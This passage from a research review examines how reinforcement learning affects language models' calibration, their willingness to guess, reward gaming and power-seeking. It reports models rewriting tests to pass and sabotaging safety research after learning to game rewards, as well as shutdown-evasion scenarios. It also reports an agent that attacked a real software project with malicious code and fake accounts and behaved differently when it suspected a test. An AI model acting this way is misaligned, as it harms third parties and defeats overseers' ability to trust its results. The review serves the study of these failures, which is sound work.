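On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other tasks, its calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of RLVR but still large. So the model's calibration carried over only partly to questions unlike those in training.

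Ma and colleagues found a larger trade-off on AIME 2024, where models trained with RLCR or another combined method were better calibrated than those trained with GRPO but noticeably less accurate. They prove that when a model is overconfident, and its confident answers tend to be right, the update that most improves accuracy partly undoes the one that improves calibration. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible policy, because the two goals can conflict during training and a run can stop before reaching that policy.

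They reward the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration, so neither score affects the other's tokens. The confidence target also depends partly on the accuracy of the whole group of rollouts. If two of eight are right, for example, that accuracy is 0.25, which is a steadier target than a single rollout's 0 or 1. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy matched GRPO's, and calibration error fell from 0.435 in the starting model to 0.128.

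Training models to state their confidence may not be the best approach. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) examines the drawbacks of relying on stated confidence, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does not use it. The second method rewards right rollouts for agreeing with the others in their group and wrong ones for disagreeing, so that a user can judge confidence by whether repeated answers match. However, the user has to generate several answers to learn how far to trust one.

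### Predicting versus acting

Reward training can also make a model worse at predicting text that other people wrote. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned on human preferences. The tuned models had higher perplexity on web pages, encyclopedia articles and recent news, and even on assistant conversations like those they were tuned for. They were still worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each type of text.

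The tuned models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own writing, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, they spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. When a tuned model answered the same prompt 100 times, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60 of the answers on average. Li and colleagues think such repeated phrases work as a hidden outline that keeps a long answer coherent.

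Li and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between acting and predicting is fundamental. An agent can plan only if it can rely on what it will do later, so it benefits from making its own behaviour predictable, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in other people's text. But a model can often tell from the context whether it is writing an answer or continuing someone else's document, and could in principle behave differently in each case. The experiments found worse prediction in a few models tuned on preferences in 2024 or earlier, which doesn't establish that RLVR must have the same effect. Where prediction does get worse, an agent deciding whether an untried action is safe would have worse forecasts of how people will respond. Li and colleagues propose keeping a separate predictor that the agent can consult.

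### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis tests how willing models are to abstain by asking factual questions they may decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The figures for the Gemini models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for the GPT-6.2 models come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

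| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the case c = 1. Carbon answered 58 per cent correctly and about 5 per cent wrongly, for a net score of 54. Opus 5.5 scored 48, which, given its guessing rate, implies about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. Opus answered more questions correctly, but its wrong guesses brought its net score below Carbon's.

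A high guessing rate doesn't always mean poor judgement. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and got 79 per cent of all the questions right. It must then have answered about 12 per cent wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. But about 87 per cent of the answers it gave were right, so answering was usually worth the risk at this penalty. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8 per cent. The rate can also vary within one model. Carbon's is 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high.

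All three leading companies use reinforcement learning as a standard part of training, so a range from 4 to 59 per cent is evidence against the idea that it inevitably makes models guess. Changes over time also count against that idea. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. On an older version of the test, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives a rate of 88 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These comparisons don't isolate the cause, because the companies' base models have no published scores on the test. The improvements could come from penalties for wrong answers, examples of abstaining in the fine-tuning data, or something else the companies changed.

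## Reward gaming and power-seeking: experiments and incidents

A model can raise its score by guessing if wrong answers aren't penalized. If it can edit the tests that check its code, it can change them to pass instead of solving the problem. Writers on AI safety expect agents to game their rewards in ways like these, and also to seek power. Reinforcement fine-tuning could cause both behaviors, but so could pretraining on text by and about people who cheat and scheme.

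### The ruthless optimiser

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, considers how an AI could do something very impressive, such as run an innovative company for years. Random actions would never achieve this, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations of how the system finds the right actions work in practice. Either it imitates people who know what to do, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about.

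Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms pursue outcomes, and Byrnes argues that they are ruthless by default. With enough optimisation, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught, and a goal of making people happy can be met by drugging them. He cites researchers who built such agents before language models became dominant and found that the agents exploited any loophole. People pursue outcomes too, but evolution gave them social instincts, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a reward that would give a machine such instincts.

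On this view, current language models are not ruthless by default, because their abilities come almost entirely from imitating people in pretraining. Byrnes supports this partly with the findings of Yue, Venhoff and their colleagues discussed earlier. He doesn't expect it to remain true of the most capable systems. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find new sciences and industries. Some process inside must have selected which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that it would have to select those that achieved results. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute what the models had learned from people. He concludes that superintelligence, whether it develops from language models or replaces them, will be ruthless unless someone finds a new way to prevent it.

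A commenter on the essay objects that reinforcement learning is a growing share of training, so evidence from 2025 may soon be out of date. The commenter also suggests that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it learns to pursue outcomes. A good enough imitator, the commenter adds, would also copy how people invent things. Byrnes replies that language models can imitate someone before or after a month of study, but can't imitate the learning in between in a way that carries over to a new subject.

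AI systems settled several open mathematical problems after Byrnes wrote the essay, which is some evidence against his account of today's models. Either imitation can take models further beyond human work than he thought, or reward already contributes more to their abilities. If reward contributes more, his warning applies to current models as well as future ones.

### The learned character

To predict text well, a model must learn to imitate many kinds of characters, including honest doctors, swindlers and science-fiction robots. According to the persona view, later training mostly selects which of these characters the model usually writes as. On this view, rewarding a narrow behaviour can change the model's conduct much more widely, because the behaviour is evidence of what the character is like. For example, someone who cheats on a test is more likely than most people to cheat elsewhere.

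If this view is right, narrow training can produce broad misconduct even without a reward, and the effect depends on what the behaviour implies about the person doing it. For example, someone who rewrites a test so that it always passes might be cheating, or might be an engineer whose employer asked them to find weaknesses in the testing system.

The persona view gives some grounds for optimism, because a decent character can also be good at mathematics, so rewarding right answers needn't replace that character. But the reward and the character conflict if the highest-scoring behaviour is something no decent person would do. Long tasks provide more opportunities for this conflict because reinforcement, unlike pretraining, can reward an early step for everything it later made possible. The persona view and Byrnes's view could therefore both be right, for different amounts or kinds of reinforcement.

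### Doubts about instrumental convergence

The usual argument that AI agents will seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find money, influence and survival useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity must show that many agents would go that far to gain power, and Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't show this.

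One of these arguments is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, a patient agent can either shut down forever or enter a room and settle permanently in any of three states. If four different rewards are assigned to these four endings in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the orders. In the other three-quarters, the agent does best by staying on. In this sense, avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" reward functions.

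Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three-quarters of the possible reward orderings. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. A sensible agent would treat all nine states as much the same, but then counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour.

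Thorstad also points out that training doesn't rearrange rewards at random. Most rearrangements of an agent's values would make it resist shutdown, but this tells us little about the agent unless its training could easily have produced one of them. And in the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which even an agent that wanted only to save whales would seek.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that advanced systems won't badly misread their instructions. He cites, among other evidence, that GPT-4o said no when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and gave the right moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question may not match what it does in a long task. He is also arguing against the claim of a permanent catastrophe, so his argument allows for a good deal of less serious misconduct.

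### Learning to game a test

To measure reward gaming, researchers need a task in which the score can differ from the real goal and both are easy to check. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the Countdown number puzzle. The model receives two files, one containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and one containing a test. It can fill in a correct expression, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that everything passes. Apart from a small reward for format, the training reward depended only on whether the test passed. A separate check, which did not affect training, showed whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

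Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the test. The others got better at the puzzle, even though gaming the test would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then took models that had not learned to game and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent, or roughly 190, had passed by gaming, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The models still almost never gamed after this training, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually gamed in 96 per cent of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent.

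A rare trick can spread fast in training if it gets more reward on average than an honest attempt. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of puzzles when it tries honestly, and rewrites the test in one attempt in 100. If a pass gets a reward of 1, an honest attempt averages 0.3 and a rewritten test gets 1, so training favours rewriting. The trick works on every puzzle, so each success can make the model more likely to use it on the others. A model that never tries the trick can't learn it this way, which may be why most of the models didn't game the tests without the supervised examples.

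The form of the gaming also suggests that Qwen2.5-7B learned it from those examples. It nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to game through reinforcement alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 supervised examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent showed gaming. Gaming started latest with the smallest share. Llama-3.2-3B ended up gaming about 80 per cent of the time whichever share it had seen. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent with the smallest share and about 50 per cent with the larger ones. Qwen had gamed about 60 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning alone, so training on honest solutions may have made it less likely to game.

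These results support part of each view. The reward spread the gaming and made it dominant, as Byrnes would expect, but in most of the models it amplified behavior they had first learned by imitation. Khalifa and colleagues also found that the trained models carried the same kind of misconduct over to ordinary programming benchmarks, where cheating includes copying the expected outputs from visible tests.

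### From gaming to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that reward gaming could lead to much worse behaviour. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes, and hinted at the loopholes in the prompt. The models learned to exploit them, and began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was to say in the training prompt that gaming was acceptable. Models trained with that prompt still gamed the tasks but did not develop the other harmful behaviours.

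Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems. They made the tests wrong, so a correct program would generally fail. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. After one pass through the problems (24 steps of GRPO), the models that had learned to game the tests did so almost every time. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in an environment with the loopholes closed.

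They then measured misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. The other two came from staged situations. In one, the model could resort to blackmail. In the other, it was a trading assistant that could expand its role at a firm by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

The five runs that were trained without any remedy and learned to game their reward had misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Their misconduct rose as they learned to game, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to. When the training prompt described gaming as acceptable, models gamed but had about the same misconduct scores as models that had never gamed.

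Reinforcement alone therefore didn't cause the misconduct, because the same algorithm didn't produce it when the loopholes were closed. The effect of the prompt is harder to explain by reward alone, because both groups of gaming models earned reward by passing the same tests with the same tricks, yet only the group without permission became worse elsewhere. The persona view predicts this, since doing something with permission doesn't suggest a bad character.

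The remedy may not work for every model. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues built similar environments in 2026 and saw no measurable benefit from the remedy in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of gaming before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents saying that gaming helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of gaming and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to game through reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. Some of the increase appeared before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

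They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between gaming and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. To test whether documents could create a new one, they wrote another set that linked gaming to consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. The original model had no such link. After training on these documents and then learning to game, the model gave consequentialist answers much more often. So what else a model learns when it learns to game depends partly on what earlier training has linked with gaming. A developer can't confirm that a link is gone by asking the model for its opinion.

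Misconduct can also spread from one task to others without reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues (2025, summarised by Jose and Stastny) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have produced similar effects by fine-tuning models on demonstrations of reward gaming, and even on certain aesthetic preferences. Wang and colleagues (2025) found features inside models that represent misaligned characters and control this spread.

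These results suggest that reinforcement learning is not the only cause of these failures. It may differ from other training in that the model produces the bad examples itself, so nobody has to write them. The reward then reinforces them, and developers who watch only the score see an improvement. More generally, a model that generates its own training data could influence what it learns.

To help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the examples, researchers could collect the rollouts in which a model gamed its reward during reinforcement learning and train a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. They could then compare how the two models behave in other settings. If both behaved equally badly, the reward would matter mainly as a source of bad examples.

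### Instrumental goals during training

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues (2025), tests power-seeking and related behaviour with 76 written scenarios in six categories, including shutdown evasion, self-copying and deception. In one scenario, an AI organising a climate conference learns that some attendees may disrupt it. The model must describe what the AI would do, including anything people might not notice at once. In another, an AI manager must report a delay to a boss who may replace it.

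He and colleagues wanted to know whether models trained by reinforcement are more likely to pursue such goals than models tuned on human preferences. Finished models are hard to compare for this purpose, because they usually also differ in their pretraining data and other fine-tuning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by testing 16 checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour. The table gives some of the results:

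| Checkpoint | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference tuning (DPO) | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 450 | 35.5% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that instrumental behaviour rises during preference tuning and early RLVR, then falls, but the early rise under RLVR is doubtful. RLVR started from the preference-tuned model, which had a rate of 38.2 per cent, and the nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0 per cent. The peak at step 200 is only six answers above the starting point, and the checkpoints on either side had rates of 34.2 and 38.2 per cent. A simpler reading is that preference tuning raised the rate, and RLVR left it about the same for several hundred steps before lowering it.

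The fall is larger, but it depends on GPT-4o's judgement. Alparslan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the answers, and the two judges agreed on 75 per cent of answers after supervised fine-tuning and 88 per cent at the end. These are exactly the shares of answers that GPT-4o judged *not* to be instrumental. The average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score at both checkpoints. Both matches would occur if Gemini had given every answer a score of zero, so its scores appear to show no instrumental behaviour at either checkpoint, and therefore no decline.

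The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have affected the result. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so later checkpoints may have run out of tokens before proposing any action.

The rate for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 35.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4 per cent after RLVR. Alparslan and colleagues did not test the model at the stages in between, so the result doesn't show how much each later stage changed the rate.

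Small changes in wording can have a larger effect than any of these training stages. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tested InstrumentalEval prompts with a short added instruction that either encouraged or discouraged instrumental behaviour. A 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model showed this behaviour 82 per cent of the time when encouraged and 3 per cent when discouraged. For two base models, the difference was only 35 to 42 percentage points, because the discouraging instruction had less effect on them. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions, which fine-tuning is supposed to improve.

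These results don't support the idea that reinforcement learning steadily increases power-seeking, but they aren't a strong test of Byrnes's view either. The models only described what they would do, and rewarding correct mathematics answers doesn't reward gathering resources. Byrnes's argument is about systems that learn to get results in the world by any available means, and training on long tasks with tools is closer to that.

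### Incidents in frontier models

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI gives the models it tests internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they are capable of. The agents had to retrieve a piece of protected data, called a flag, from a simulated network. Instead, some of them took action against real people and organisations.

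The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), counts 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that they occurred in ten of the attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 attempts. That is about one in five, compared with one of the other 79 attempts.

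In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm. The behaviour resembles reward gaming, because the task had a clear measure of success and the model pursued it by means nobody had approved. The model also used the fake accounts to gain influence, but only as a means to obtain a single flag, so the incident is at most weak evidence that a model would seek lasting power.

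The model may have treated everything it could reach as part of the exercise. The institute had not told the agents to stay off the internet. Axios reported in August that the researchers did not yet know when the agent had recognized that its actions were real (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models. The correct moral answer that Thorstad got from GPT-4o is therefore poor evidence of how a model will act when it has a task to finish.

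*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the lower attack rate may not carry over to ordinary use.

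In four other incidents, the model's mistake was more excusable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, so the results provide little evidence about how often models game their tests inside a closed environment.

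In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Reward gaming seems to be more common. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, o4-mini tampered with tests, and they cite several reports of models doing much the same in the environments developers use for real training.

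Incidents rarely show which training stage caused the behavior. A reward for capturing flags could teach a model to keep trying every possible route, including forbidden ones. Pretraining data also includes many accounts of people who attack software projects and invent false identities, and a model in the middle of a hacking exercise might act as those people do. Supervised examples may contribute too, as they did in *Countdown-Code*. Similar behavior across several companies' models doesn't show which stage was responsible, because all of the models went through pretraining and several kinds of fine-tuning.

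A developer could learn more by replaying the July scenario with checkpoints from each stage of training. A base model might attack less often only because it can't get far enough through a long task for an attack to be possible. To keep this difference in skill from skewing the comparison, the developer would have to start every checkpoint at the point where an attack is possible, with the same record of earlier steps.
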